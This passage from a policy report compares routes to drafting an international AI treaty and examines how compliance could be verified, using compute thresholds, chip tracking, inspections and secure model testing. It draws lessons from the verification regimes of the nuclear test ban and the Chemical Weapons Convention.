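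A party could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement started to build one, the parties would have time to respond before the country finished.

This design fits the coalition route best, though it is closer to MIRI's draft than to the Call because it works only if both the United States and China sign. It leaves about 160 UN members to join a text they did not write. But the decision they may care about most, when and on what terms development resumes, would come later, and they could influence it if they had seats in the new organisation by then. The leading powers would probably resist an organisation in which other states could outvote them on when their companies may train larger models.

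The postponement is also less risky than in WHO's Pandemic Agreement, which cannot take effect until members settle its annex. Under Finke's plan the cap applies from the start, so a deadlock over the next stage would delay the return to larger models but leave the cap in place, at least until governments began to withdraw.

### A framework convention for all states

The best-known design for universal drafting is a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges, which Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed in June 2024 for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Its three tasks would be to share the benefits of AI, reduce its global risks, and make legitimate decisions about its future.

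Protocols would set out the detailed duties, so states could take them on at different speeds. A protocol on incident reporting might be ready within a year or two and attract almost every state. One on limits to AI training might take much longer and matter mainly to the few countries that host the largest data centres. A third might cover access to computing power and training for officials. As in the pandemic talks, developing countries would keep their leverage only if negotiators linked the protocol on access to the one on limits.

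The proposal, like the treaty drafts of 2023, including one by Miotti and Wasil that Finke cites, predates the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the talks between Washington and Beijing, and the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. The General Assembly has still not given anyone a mandate to negotiate such a convention. The institution in the Call could serve as a starting point, because a conference convened to design it could also agree on general duties.

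The conference could keep the default two-thirds rule, which would require 129 votes to adopt the text if all 193 UN members voted, or it could choose consensus.

| | Two powers first | Willing states first | All states from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | The United States and China | The founding governments; under the Call, UN members would design the institution | All delegations, through a chair and drafting groups |
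| How others join | They accept a finished text, in return for access to AI or under threat of sanctions | They endorse or ratify when they wish | They negotiate from the first session, then ratify the convention and choose protocols |
| Decision rule | Consensus on a council of two, which may grow | The founders choose; the Call has none | Two thirds by default, or consensus |
| What a state without AI experts gains | Answers to its complaints, a right to request inspections, and no regular contribution | Access to expertise and evaluation, if the founders pay for it | A say on the text and a chance to trade its support for money and access |

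### How fast could each route be?

Two governments can exchange drafts more quickly than 193, but their advantage in past negotiations has been modest. The NPT took about twenty months from the start of bilateral talks to the General Assembly's vote, while the multilateral landmine ban took only fourteen from invitation to signature. The law of the sea conference took nine years, and Scher and colleagues describe the bilateral START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons as the product of nine years of intermittent negotiation.

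The number of drafters thus seems to matter less than whether they already want roughly the same thing. The landmine ban was quick because governments that did not want it stayed away or left, while START was slow because neither side could leave out the other. A treaty on AI between the United States and China would face the same difficulty as START, and another because the United States thinks it is winning. Trump told reporters in September that the country was ahead by at least a year, while Finke puts the gap at around seven months. On either figure, Washington would have to give up something it values.

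Even fourteen months is long compared with the four months a company has taken to build a leading data centre. How quickly an agreement can be changed after adoption may therefore matter more than how quickly it is drafted. MIRI's council could change a threshold in an afternoon if both members agreed. A universal treaty could come close to this speed only if its parties let a smaller body adjust the technical numbers and kept decisions about the treaty's purpose for themselves.

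### Would other states accept the result?

The NPT shows that most states will accept a text drafted by two powers if they see a benefit and have time to amend it. Scher and colleagues also expect nearly all countries to follow once they understand the danger. They may be right about a simple ban, since a government that believed there was a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, the figure they use, would hardly stay out because it had little say in the drafting.

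Their draft goes much further than a ban. Article XII lets any party take "Protective Actions", from cyberattacks to military strikes, on credible evidence that a state or company is about to develop superintelligence. Other parties promise not to retaliate if the actions are measured. Under the draft, these actions must be a last resort and not a pretext for conquest. The Council would review each one afterwards, but if it needs consensus to find fault, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. A country that has a data centre but cannot defend it would then depend on these two rivals to restrain each other.

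The two founders could remove part of this objection without giving up much. They could publish their draft early and leave months for amendments, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, and give elected members a share in the Council's decisions. If the Council needed the consent of both powers and a majority of, say, nine elected members, the elected members could block a decision together, but none could do so alone. Revision would be slower than if only the two powers decided, but much faster than if all eleven members had vetoes.

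Nobody can accuse the Call's signatories of imposing anything, but more than half of the 20 states are European. A treaty they wrote among themselves might look to many developing countries like the Council of Europe's convention, a finished text that like-minded states present to everyone else. Kenya, Kazakhstan and South Africa could help to counter that impression if they drafted the text as well as signing it.

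A universal conference would have the strongest claim to speak for everyone, but governments without AI companies would want technology and finance in return for their support. Agreeing to this is worthwhile if the treaty needs those governments' votes or has to apply in their territory, for example to stop developers from moving data centres abroad. Their support is worth less to the United States and China in an agreement that mainly restrains American and Chinese companies.

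### If one leading power refuses

MIRI's route fails immediately if either the United States or China refuses. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Even a pause by both countries would probably gain only a couple of years if nobody else took part. The two could use export controls and sanctions against a smaller country that stayed out. It is hard to see what the draft could do about a nuclear-armed country that led in AI and declined to join, since the last resort in Article XII would then risk the kind of catastrophe the treaty is supposed to prevent.

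Finke's coalition has the same weakness and could also fail later. He thinks the parties might be able to leave under the Vienna Convention's rule on a fundamental change of circumstances if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than they had. The cap would then protect people only while everyone outside the agreement remained well behind.

Willing states can at least begin without the United States or China. If they wanted to put pressure on either, the signatory of the Call best placed to do so would probably be the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government already restricts sales to China, largely at American urging. As a NATO member, the Netherlands would find it far harder to use the machines to put pressure on the United States, and its support for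 the Call is no evidence that it would try.

In a negotiation open to all states, a leading power could block the text under consensus or stay out of a treaty that the others adopted by vote. Either way, the training runs that the other states most wanted to control would continue.

Limits on training need American and Chinese consent whoever drafts them, and by December 2026 neither government had offered it. The choice of drafters matters more for everything else. Willing states and the UN can already agree on what counts as a serious incident, set up shared evaluation and design the institution that the Call proposes, including seats for countries without experts. If an accident later persuaded Washington and Beijing to accept limits in a hurry, they could set the numerical limits themselves and hand the monitoring to an organisation that already had staff, rules and members. They might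 still prefer a council of two, but excluding the others would then be their choice, and governments asked to sign could point to a working alternative.

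## What would have to be checked under an AI agreement?

An organisation monitoring an AI agreement would need different evidence for each promise in it. Governments might promise, for example, to report large training runs, keep every run below a compute limit, test models before release and report serious incidents.

Other governments can check a reported run by asking to see the code, counting the chips and comparing the operator's account with the electricity the site used. A limit on the size of runs is harder to check, because a government that claims to have kept it is claiming that nobody on its territory has done a larger run. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), describes this as an asymmetric burden of proof, in which a single hidden run would disprove the claim but no single inspection can prove it.

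Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that inspectors would confirm that declared chips did what the state said they did and that the resulting models have the required properties. Inspectors would also have to account for the remaining time on those chips and look for undeclared data centres.

Checking a promise to test models requires evidence that the testers saw the same model the company released and that their tests can detect the danger. Under a promise to report incidents, a government that reports nothing may have had no incidents or may be hiding one. Sometimes the victim reveals the incident, as Australia did after the breach of its health data portal. The United States and China have not yet tried such a promise with each other, since their incident channel was still not operational in mid-November, according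 to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Governments can also make promises that nobody knows how to verify. The US-China understanding on military AI may be one, since an inspector cannot tell from the outside of a drone whether a person has to approve its targets. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort.

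### From a reporting rule to chip-hours

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require governments to report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before it starts. MIRI's proposed agreement uses the same two thresholds. Under the companion draft, the report must include the training code and an estimate of the total compute, and inspectors get supervised access to the data. The run can go ahead if the new agency does not reply within 30 days, although the agency can extend this deadline.

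The draft measures computing capacity in units of one H100, an Nvidia AI chip that can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If an H100 averages 40 per cent of its maximum speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a run of 10²⁴ operations (FLOP) would take one chip 2.5 billion seconds, or about 694,000 chip-hours. A thousand chips would finish it in about 29 days.

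The reporting threshold is a hundred times lower, at about 6,900 chip-hours. Sixteen chips would reach it in 18 days but would need almost five years to reach the ban. This helps explain why the draft also requires owners to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Sixteen of these chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would have to declare anything.

Any government can check this arithmetic, but not whether the operator used 1,000 chips for 29 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed. If the chips had run at 50 per cent, the training run would have reached 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP and broken the ban.

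How much inspectors can safely miss depends on where negotiators set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling advanced AI. Four of them limit training compute, at levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At the speed assumed above, an undeclared site would need the following times to exceed each limit.

| Limit (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Time with 1,000 chips | Time with 10,000 chips |
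|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 694,000 | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | 9½ months | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | 694 million | 79 years | 8 years |

Under the highest limit, inspectors could overlook a site with 10,000 chips for years before it did any harm, whereas under the lowest, overlooking even 1,000 chips for a month could be harmful. But the highest limit, 10²⁷ FLOP, would also allow training runs about 250 times as large as that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so negotiators who wanted to keep covering the same capabilities would have to lower the limit over time, towards the levels that are hardest to check.

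### Seven sources of evidence

The table draws on the RAND and Oxford reports and on an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

| Source | What it can show | Readiness | Skill and access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What a state says it is doing | Ready | Officials who can fill in and compare forms |
| Chip inventories and sales records | How many chips each owner should have | A register within a year; gaps for chips already sold | Auditors and customs officers; manufacturers' records |
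| Data-centre inspections | Whether the declared chips are there | Ready, if governments admit inspectors | Trained inspectors; entry to the site |
| Records of what chips computed | Whether the chips did the declared work | Prototypes | Chip and security engineers; equipment inside the data centre |
| Independent model tests | What a model can do | Usable for commercial models, not yet between hostile states | Specialists in testing, sometimes weapons experts; access to the model |
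| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether staff know of a violation | Ready, but of uncertain effect | Interviewers who understand the work; contact with staff |
| National technical means | Large sites, and sometimes secret plans | Ready, for a few states | Satellites and intelligence services; no consent from the other state |

Inspectors could follow new chips fairly easily, because so few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all the most advanced processors, and three firms make the memory they need. Chips already sold are harder to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It identified the buildings for only 15 per cent, although it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace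 many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. One per cent of that million could exceed the 10²⁴ limit in three days.

Governments could test some export checks before they had a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends this and sorts methods by how established and how intrusive they are. One relatively established method is to compare a buyer's declared use of the chips with its line of business. A newer one is to measure how quickly a chip answers a server whose location is known. For example, a reply through optical fibre that takes a thousandth of a second must come from within about 100 kilometres. Neither requires a visit. However, Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could protect such a system against a determined government, and expected secure replacements to take at least two years.

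Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras as soon as governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet, though even a perfect count shows only that the chips are present. The number of visits depends on the smallest size of site that must be inspected. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten puts the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An inspectorate might manage to visit every site above 10 megawatts but hardly every site above 0.1, which is one reason the treaty drafts would move AI chips into fewer buildings.

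Satellite images can show the cooling equipment of a data centre with about 10,000 H100 chips, which use 10 megawatts. In one study, a program that classified data centres found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel. Four sites is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than researchers with public images. But other states would find secret intelligence hard to check, as Baker and colleagues point out, so an accusation based on it would mainly persuade the accuser's allies.

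Scher and Thiergart expect staff interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, while Baker and colleagues consider their effect unclear because it depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. Neither view has yet been tested under an AI agreement. Information from staff would be especially important under a ban on certain kinds of research, because that research might leave little trace in chip records. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that few people can currently advance the most capable systems, so inspectors would have few people to interview. It also predicts that AI will take over much of the research, and AI agents would probably be less useful witnesses than people.

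### Testing a model without revealing it

CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* reports that the UN's Scientific Advisory Board counts proof that safety tests were done properly as part of AI verification. Providing this proof may require protecting both the developer's and the tester's secrets. A developer does not want to hand over its model, and a tester who asks about biological weapons may not want to reveal the questions. A company that knew the questions could also train its model to pass.

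*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration that addressed both concerns. The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American developer Anthropic each inspected the code for a test. A protected computer then ran the code on data that the participants kept from one another, and it released only the result. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use this approach at scale today, but would not rely on it to protect state secrets, because its designers did not build it to withstand a serious attempt by the United States or China to break in.

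A secure computer also does not improve the test itself. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing AI models is still young. A state might therefore prove beyond doubt that its model had passed a test that missed the danger.

### What prototypes had achieved by late 2026

The main gap is in showing what chips computed. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, which would be 2030 if counted from their report's publication. Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to address every obstacle they identified, but they expect the devices to remain open to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress. Their methods are also meant for thousands of chips running for several months, but three thousand chips running for three months would perform about nine times as many operations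 as MIRI's limit allows.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft by Cankaya, describes how inspectors could check declared computations. Devices on the data centre's cables record a digital fingerprint of everything that passes through, while the operator keeps the data. Inspectors later choose some of the fingerprints at random. The operator puts the matching data into a sealed computer, which repeats the calculation and reports only whether the result fits the declaration.

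Random checks can be enough if the records are complete. If inspectors check one record in a hundred and a forbidden run has left 300 records, they have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. The system would need fewer human inspectors, but somebody would still have to guard the equipment and inspect it from time to time. Cankaya wants such detailed records because it is hard to tell from total FLOP whether people use a model for a forbidden purpose.

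Engineers have started to build parts of a verification system. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot system the firm is building to repeat calculations from a single rack of Nvidia chips.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a more demanding test. The company is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100s each, inside a government-funded research institute. The equipment should show where the chips are, what work they do and which model they have loaded. The institute's team then tries to defeat it, using a plan that Lucid does not see in advance. The results will be public even if the equipment fails.

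One target is to estimate compute from power use to within 10 per cent. That error would matter near a limit, since a run measured at 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP might have exceeded 10²⁴. Lucid itself says the system is not good enough for a treaty. Nobody has worked out how to scale it from 16 chips to 100,000, and it cannot detect chips that a state has not declared.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets out a design for recording all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, without requiring rival states to trust the same processor. It does not address undeclared chips. According to the paper, a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, so money is not the main obstacle at this stage.

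Other ways to check a calculation also have problems. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, explains that repeating a calculation does not always give an identical result, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order. One researcher presented a prototype that deals with this. Mathematical proofs that a calculation took place as claimed reveal no secrets, but producing them has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than the calculation itself. Researchers have narrowed that gap in the past two years.

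Delays in improving monitoring can make a pause in AI development harder to sustain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries and finds that they can sustain it only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. If computing power keeps growing during the pause, a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other less time to respond. Monitoring that is good enough in the first year may therefore be too slow in the third. Better monitoring could also make governments more willing to negotiate. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could widen the scope for cooperation between the United States and China.

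### Which states could do the work?

Any state can check whether a declaration is internally consistent and compare it with earlier declarations, company reports and sales records. It can also keep a register of the chips on its territory, report incidents there and protect whistleblowers. These tasks take a few trained officials and can expose a false declaration that was carelessly prepared, though probably not a careful one.

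States could delegate most of the work that requires training and access. An inspectorate could count chips, watch camera footage, interview staff and study commercial satellite images for all parties. Once specialists had shown that monitoring devices and agreed model tests worked, it could run those too. A state without its own experts would then need to be able to trust the inspectorate, but would not need to repeat its work.

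Only a few states can now design such devices, search advanced chips for hidden weaknesses or run large intelligence operations abroad. Testing whether a model can help with weapons also requires knowledge that governments have good reason not to spread. States may also lack access to the models they would need to test. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in early 2026 because it could assist cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, by the commentator tomsmilton.

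Somebody also has to decide what a suspicious result means. A fingerprint that does not match may indicate cheating or a faulty chip. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if governments treated every technical error as a violation, but that cheating would become less risky if they accepted every excuse. He proposes that the parties agree in advance on a series of increasingly detailed investigations. If the American and Chinese engineers still disagreed at the end, a government without experts would have to decide whom to believe.

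## How have states without experts taken part in verifying other treaties?

Governments without laboratories have had to decide whom to believe about nuclear tests and chemical attacks. Four arrangements have helped them: shared data, an international inspectorate, votes on whether to inspect, and exercises in which they tried out verification methods with better-equipped states. Some of these let a state without experts influence the findings, while others mostly let it receive them.

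### Exchanging earthquake data before there was a treaty

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does. To tell the two apart and find the source, seismologists compare the arrival times and shapes of the waves at many stations. One country's stations rarely surround the event, so even a skilled seismologist needs other countries' records.

In 1976 the disarmament negotiators in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how states could exchange such records. The group met once or twice a year for almost eighteen years to design a monitoring system for a complete test ban before multilateral talks on the ban opened there in January 1994.

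The experts divided the data into two levels. Level I was a few measurements from each recording, such as a wave's arrival time and strength, and Level II was the recording itself. Level I data was small enough that in 1984 the group could test exchanging it over the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunications network, which already connected national weather services. The group told the Conference on Disarmament that such tests had provided technical information "previously unavailable". *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment*, by Romney, Huszar and colleagues, describes an exchange over the same network in which 37 countries sent in reports. A country could contribute using seismographs it had bought to study earthquakes.

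In 1987 the group agreed on a larger experiment that included full recordings. By then it had a broad membership, and one of its reports to the Conference on Disarmament lists experts from 32 countries, including Egypt, Indonesia, Kenya, Peru and Zambia, who had presented national research. A third test began full operation on 1 January 1995, a year into the treaty talks, so negotiators could watch a working model of the system they were discussing.

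Ringdal (1996) gives the group much of the credit for making seismic monitoring the most developed of the treaty's four technologies. He was not a neutral judge, since he had been the group's scientific secretary for all twenty years, according to his institute, NORSAR. But his role also shows that someone from a country without nuclear weapons, in his case Norway, could help to run the group that designed the system for detecting nuclear tests.

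But Norway had excellent seismologists, and Kenya and Zambia had at least some. The group gave influence to states without nuclear weapons, including several poor ones, but it could do little for a state with no experts to send.

The scientists also had less influence once political bargaining began. ACRONYM Reports' *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) describes how the five recognised nuclear powers made deals with one another on verification and on what the treaty would ban. The preamble became one of the few parts of the text that other states still hoped to change. A Russian chaired the group on verification, but some of those other states held important posts too. An Egyptian ambassador chaired the working group on legal questions and a Moroccan one led consultations on the future Executive Council, according to a report of the Conference on Disarmament.

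### What the test ban network sends to its members

The monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The test ban organisation in Vienna (CTBTO) runs it provisionally because the treaty is not in force. By the end of 2025, 293 of the stations had met all the technical requirements, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

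| Type of station | Number planned | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Waves in the ground |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles in the air and, at half of the stations, radioactive gases |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low sounds in the atmosphere |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |

The stations send their data to an International Data Centre in Vienna, which analyses them and passes the raw data and the results to the signatories. Most signatories, well over a hundred countries, receive them through a national data centre, often a small office in a geological survey, university or nuclear agency.

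The text adopted by the UN General Assembly gives all parties an "equal right of verification", irrespective of their technical and financial capabilities, and entitles each of them to all the data, not just a summary. This is unusual in arms control, where states that own satellites normally decide who sees the images.

The Vienna analysts publish lists of events and screen out those that look like earthquakes or ordinary industrial blasts. An event that stays on the list after screening could still be natural. The analysts do not announce that a country has tested a weapon, because under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, final judgements about an event "remain the responsibility of States Parties". This protects the analysts from having to accuse a member government, but it leaves the hardest step to governments that may have no seismologist.

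Under the Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, any party can ask the International Data Centre in Vienna to analyse a particular event free of charge, and can supply extra data of its own. The result counts as the requesting state's product, though all the other parties may see it. A party can also have the centre screen events using that party's own criteria. A state without experts can therefore choose which events the centre analyses and how it screens them, even if it cannot check the centre's work.

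A state without experts can also contribute evidence by hosting monitoring stations. Cameroon, Palau, Paraguay and Senegal do this under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has the host own and operate the stations. The host therefore has some power over the findings, because it can stop sending data. Several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data in August 2019 after a fatal explosion at a missile test site. There are so many stations that one in a neighbouring country will often record the same event, but not always as well.

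North Korea's six nuclear explosions have been the system's best test so far. Twenty-two stations helped to locate the first, in 2006, and 189 helped to locate the sixth, in 2017, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). The area in which the explosion had probably taken place shrank from 880 to 109 square kilometres, partly because the network had grown and partly because the last explosion was much larger. An inspection under the treaty may cover up to 1,000 square kilometres, so either estimate would have been precise enough to guide inspectors.

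Signatories received the data almost immediately, and many condemned the tests. But North Korea had announced all six, so governments did not need the network to know who was responsible.

A disputed accusation is harder to settle. At the end of 2025, President Trump accused China and Russia of conducting nuclear tests, according to European Interest's *Nuclear weapons monitor warns over risk of escalation*. Any signatory with access to the monitoring data could look for a matching event without asking the United States for its intelligence. Finding nothing would not disprove the accusation, however, because the network can miss a very small explosion. Only on-site inspectors could then investigate further, and they cannot be sent yet.

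### How many states use the data?

In 2025 about 2,000 people from 153 states were authorised to use the data, according to CTBTO. The other 34 signatories, almost one in five, had no access, although it would have cost them nothing extra. CTBTO also acknowledges that some states with access make limited use of it. These states have an average of 13 users each, but having an account is weak evidence that the holder uses it or that a foreign ministry would ask them for advice in a crisis.

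The obstacles seem to be mostly practical. A state can evidently go for years without using its right to data because nobody has filled in a form, found an office or replaced a broken computer. Since 2022 the National Data Centres for All programme has helped 17 states to set up or revive a centre, including Latvia and Somalia in 2025. It has supplied equipment to 19 states and helped 13 to open or reactivate accounts. CTBTO also translated the form for designating a data centre into French, for French-speaking states that had no centre.

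The CTBTO has trained more than 12,700 station operators and data centre staff since 1999. It is now studying how the new centres use the data and interviewing their staff. The figures published so far cover equipment, accounts and trainees, but not how often a government has reached its own conclusion about a suspicious event.

Money is unlikely to keep the poorest states away. Members share the organisation's costs on the UN's scale, which has a minimum rate of 0.001 per cent, or about 1,400 dollars a year on the 2025 budget of 139 million dollars. Salaries for people who can read the data cost far more. Hosts of the 120 auxiliary seismic stations must also pay to run and maintain them, unless another state volunteers the money.

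States have more reason to keep a data centre open if it is useful between nuclear tests, which may be decades apart. The stations that detect nuclear tests also detect the earthquakes that cause tsunamis, and in 2025 Cuba and Peru became the 21st and 22nd states to sign agreements to use the data for tsunami warnings. A seismologist who works with the data every week will be much better prepared to judge a suspected test.

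### Inspectors who work for every member

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, relies on inspectors because the contents of a chemical plant, unlike seismic waves, cannot be detected from a thousand kilometres away. Its members declare their relevant military and industrial sites, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague visit the sites to check whether the declarations are accurate.

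The OPCW's secretariat hires its own inspectors from among the citizens of member states. Under the convention, it must put competence first but also seek a wide geographical spread. Inspectors may not take instructions from their governments. The secretariat trains them in safety, equipment and the treaty's rules, and new inspectors learn on site from experienced colleagues. Most staff may serve for only about seven years, so former inspectors regularly go home with skills that their governments can use.

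A government sees each inspector's name in advance and may refuse that person, but it cannot remove anyone from a team that is already on its way. Once on site, the team compares the plant with the declaration, examines records and equipment, interviews staff and may take samples.

If the inspectors need a sample analysed elsewhere, the secretariat sends parts of it to at least two designated laboratories. These belong to member states and must keep passing the OPCW's proficiency tests to stay designated, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains. In each test, a laboratory has to identify the relevant chemicals in samples without being told what they contain. A government without a laboratory can thus rely on two that have recently passed these tests and whose results must agree. But most of the designated laboratories are in Europe, North America and Asia, so the states that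 most need the analysis rarely carry it out.

The OPCW also shares less information with its members than the CTBTO does. An inspection report may contain a company's trade secrets, so members not involved in a routine inspection normally get summaries. A state without experts therefore has little means of checking a finding about an ordinary chemical plant, and the same is largely true of a state with experts.

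Members have more influence over which questions the inspectorate may answer. In Syria, the OPCW's fact-finding mission could at first report whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who had used them. In June 2018 members voted 82 to 24 to have the secretariat identify those responsible. Russia called the decision illegitimate, partly because 111 of the 193 members had not supported it, as Orakhelashvili (2020) recounts in the *International Organizations Law Review*. The 111 include governments that abstained or were absent. Of those that voted for or against, 77 per cent were in favour, above the required two thirds.

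The investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Few of the 87 governments could have analysed a soil sample for sarin. The investigation gave them grounds for a decision, though some would probably have voted with their allies whatever it found. Another 57 members did not vote, so even with a finished report, nearly half of the membership took neither side.

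A government has to request any OPCW investigation of a suspicious site in a member state. Neither the OPCW nor its director-general can request one on their own authority, as FDD (2021), an American think tank, points out.

### Thirty votes to start, or thirty-one to stop

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The test ban treaty has a similar procedure, called an on-site inspection. Under both treaties, an elected Executive Council can prevent the visit, but a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, while an on-site inspection needs the council's approval.

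| | Test ban treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 51 | 41 |
| If the council cannot agree | No inspection | The inspection goes ahead |
| Votes needed | 30 to approve | 31 (three quarters) to stop |
| Time to decide | 96 hours | 12 hours |
| Vote for the accuser and the accused | No | No |

The difference matters most for members that abstain, because an abstention is in effect a vote against inspecting under the first treaty and a vote for inspecting under the second. Suppose a third of each council believes the accusation, a third rejects it, and a third cannot tell and abstains. In the test ban council, 17 members would vote for the inspection, 13 short of the 30 needed, so it would not take place. In the chemical weapons council, at most 14 would vote to stop the inspection, less than half the number needed, so it would go ahead.

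Abstentions are common when governments hear conflicting technical claims. In April 2018, after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Russia asked the chemical weapons council to back a joint investigation with Britain. Six members voted for the proposal, 15 voted against it and 17 abstained. Some of the 17 may have understood the chemistry but not wanted to offend either side.

The chemical weapons rule favours a small state that wants an inspection. If the state suspects a factory across the border, the inspection goes ahead unless 31 council members vote within twelve hours to stop it, so the state does not have to persuade any of them. The accused state's friends have very little time to collect 31 votes, especially from delegates who need instructions from home. Council seats are less valuable under this rule, because a member has influence only as part of a very large majority.

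Under the test ban treaty, a state that requests an inspection needs 30 of the council's 51 votes within four days. A small state might struggle to get them against a powerful neighbour, but so might a great power with a weak case. This gives council members without laboratories more bargaining power. The treaty reserves at least a third of each region's seats for states with relevant nuclear capabilities, based on criteria such as how many monitoring stations they host, which comes to at least 20 seats across the six regions. If only those 20 seats were held by capable states, they would need ten more votes to approve an inspection, while the other 31 members could approve one without them.

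States without experts probably have a little less influence than this suggests. Regions choose whom to nominate, so technically capable states can take more than their minimum number of seats, and a government that depends on one of them for aid may follow its lead. But one seat in each region rotates alphabetically among the states that have waited longest, so countries that would rarely win an election are guaranteed a turn.

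States without technical expertise can also help vote powerful states off a treaty's council. In 2023 Russia lost its seat on the chemical weapons council for the first time, and Ukraine won one, according to FDD (2024). Countries that cannot make or detect chemical weapons each had one vote in that election, the same as the United States.

A state without satellites can also make a credible case for an inspection under the test ban treaty, since a request may rest on data from the monitoring system, the state's own intelligence or both. If the council finds a request frivolous or abusive, it can make the requesting state pay for the preparations and suspend its right to request inspections or to sit on the council. The risk of these penalties may discourage a government that can't judge its own evidence.

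Inspection teams under the test ban treaty have up to 40 members, none of them from the accusing or the accused state. Other states can nominate candidates, and the treaty's organization, CTBTO, has about 240 trained people on a provisional list. In 2025, 45 experts from 21 countries practised with inspection equipment in Austria. CTBTO planned its next full-scale field exercise for Namibia in 2026, after Sri Lanka withdrew as host.

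The 30-vote threshold was a compromise that the United States and China reached between themselves in August 1996. The United States wanted inspections to be easy to start, while China wanted a two-thirds majority, which would have been 34 votes. Other states therefore had little part in making the rule that gives them most of their power over test ban inspections.

### Neither procedure has been used

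States cannot request an inspection under the test ban treaty until it enters into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force for almost thirty years, but no member is known to have requested a challenge inspection. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but did not request one.

Governments have several reasons not to request a challenge inspection. A request can reveal what their intelligence services know. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to have been cleared, and it may demand an inspection in return. Members have also come to see a challenge as a hostile act, and the longer they go without one, the harder it becomes to request one.

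This reluctance may have had a downside. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its partners should have requested an inspection in April 2018 instead of launching air strikes. An inspection would have given other governments evidence to judge, instead of leaving them to trust the three countries that carried out the strikes. But Syria could have moved its chemicals while the inspectors were travelling, and the OPCW was already investigating the attack at Douma through a different process.

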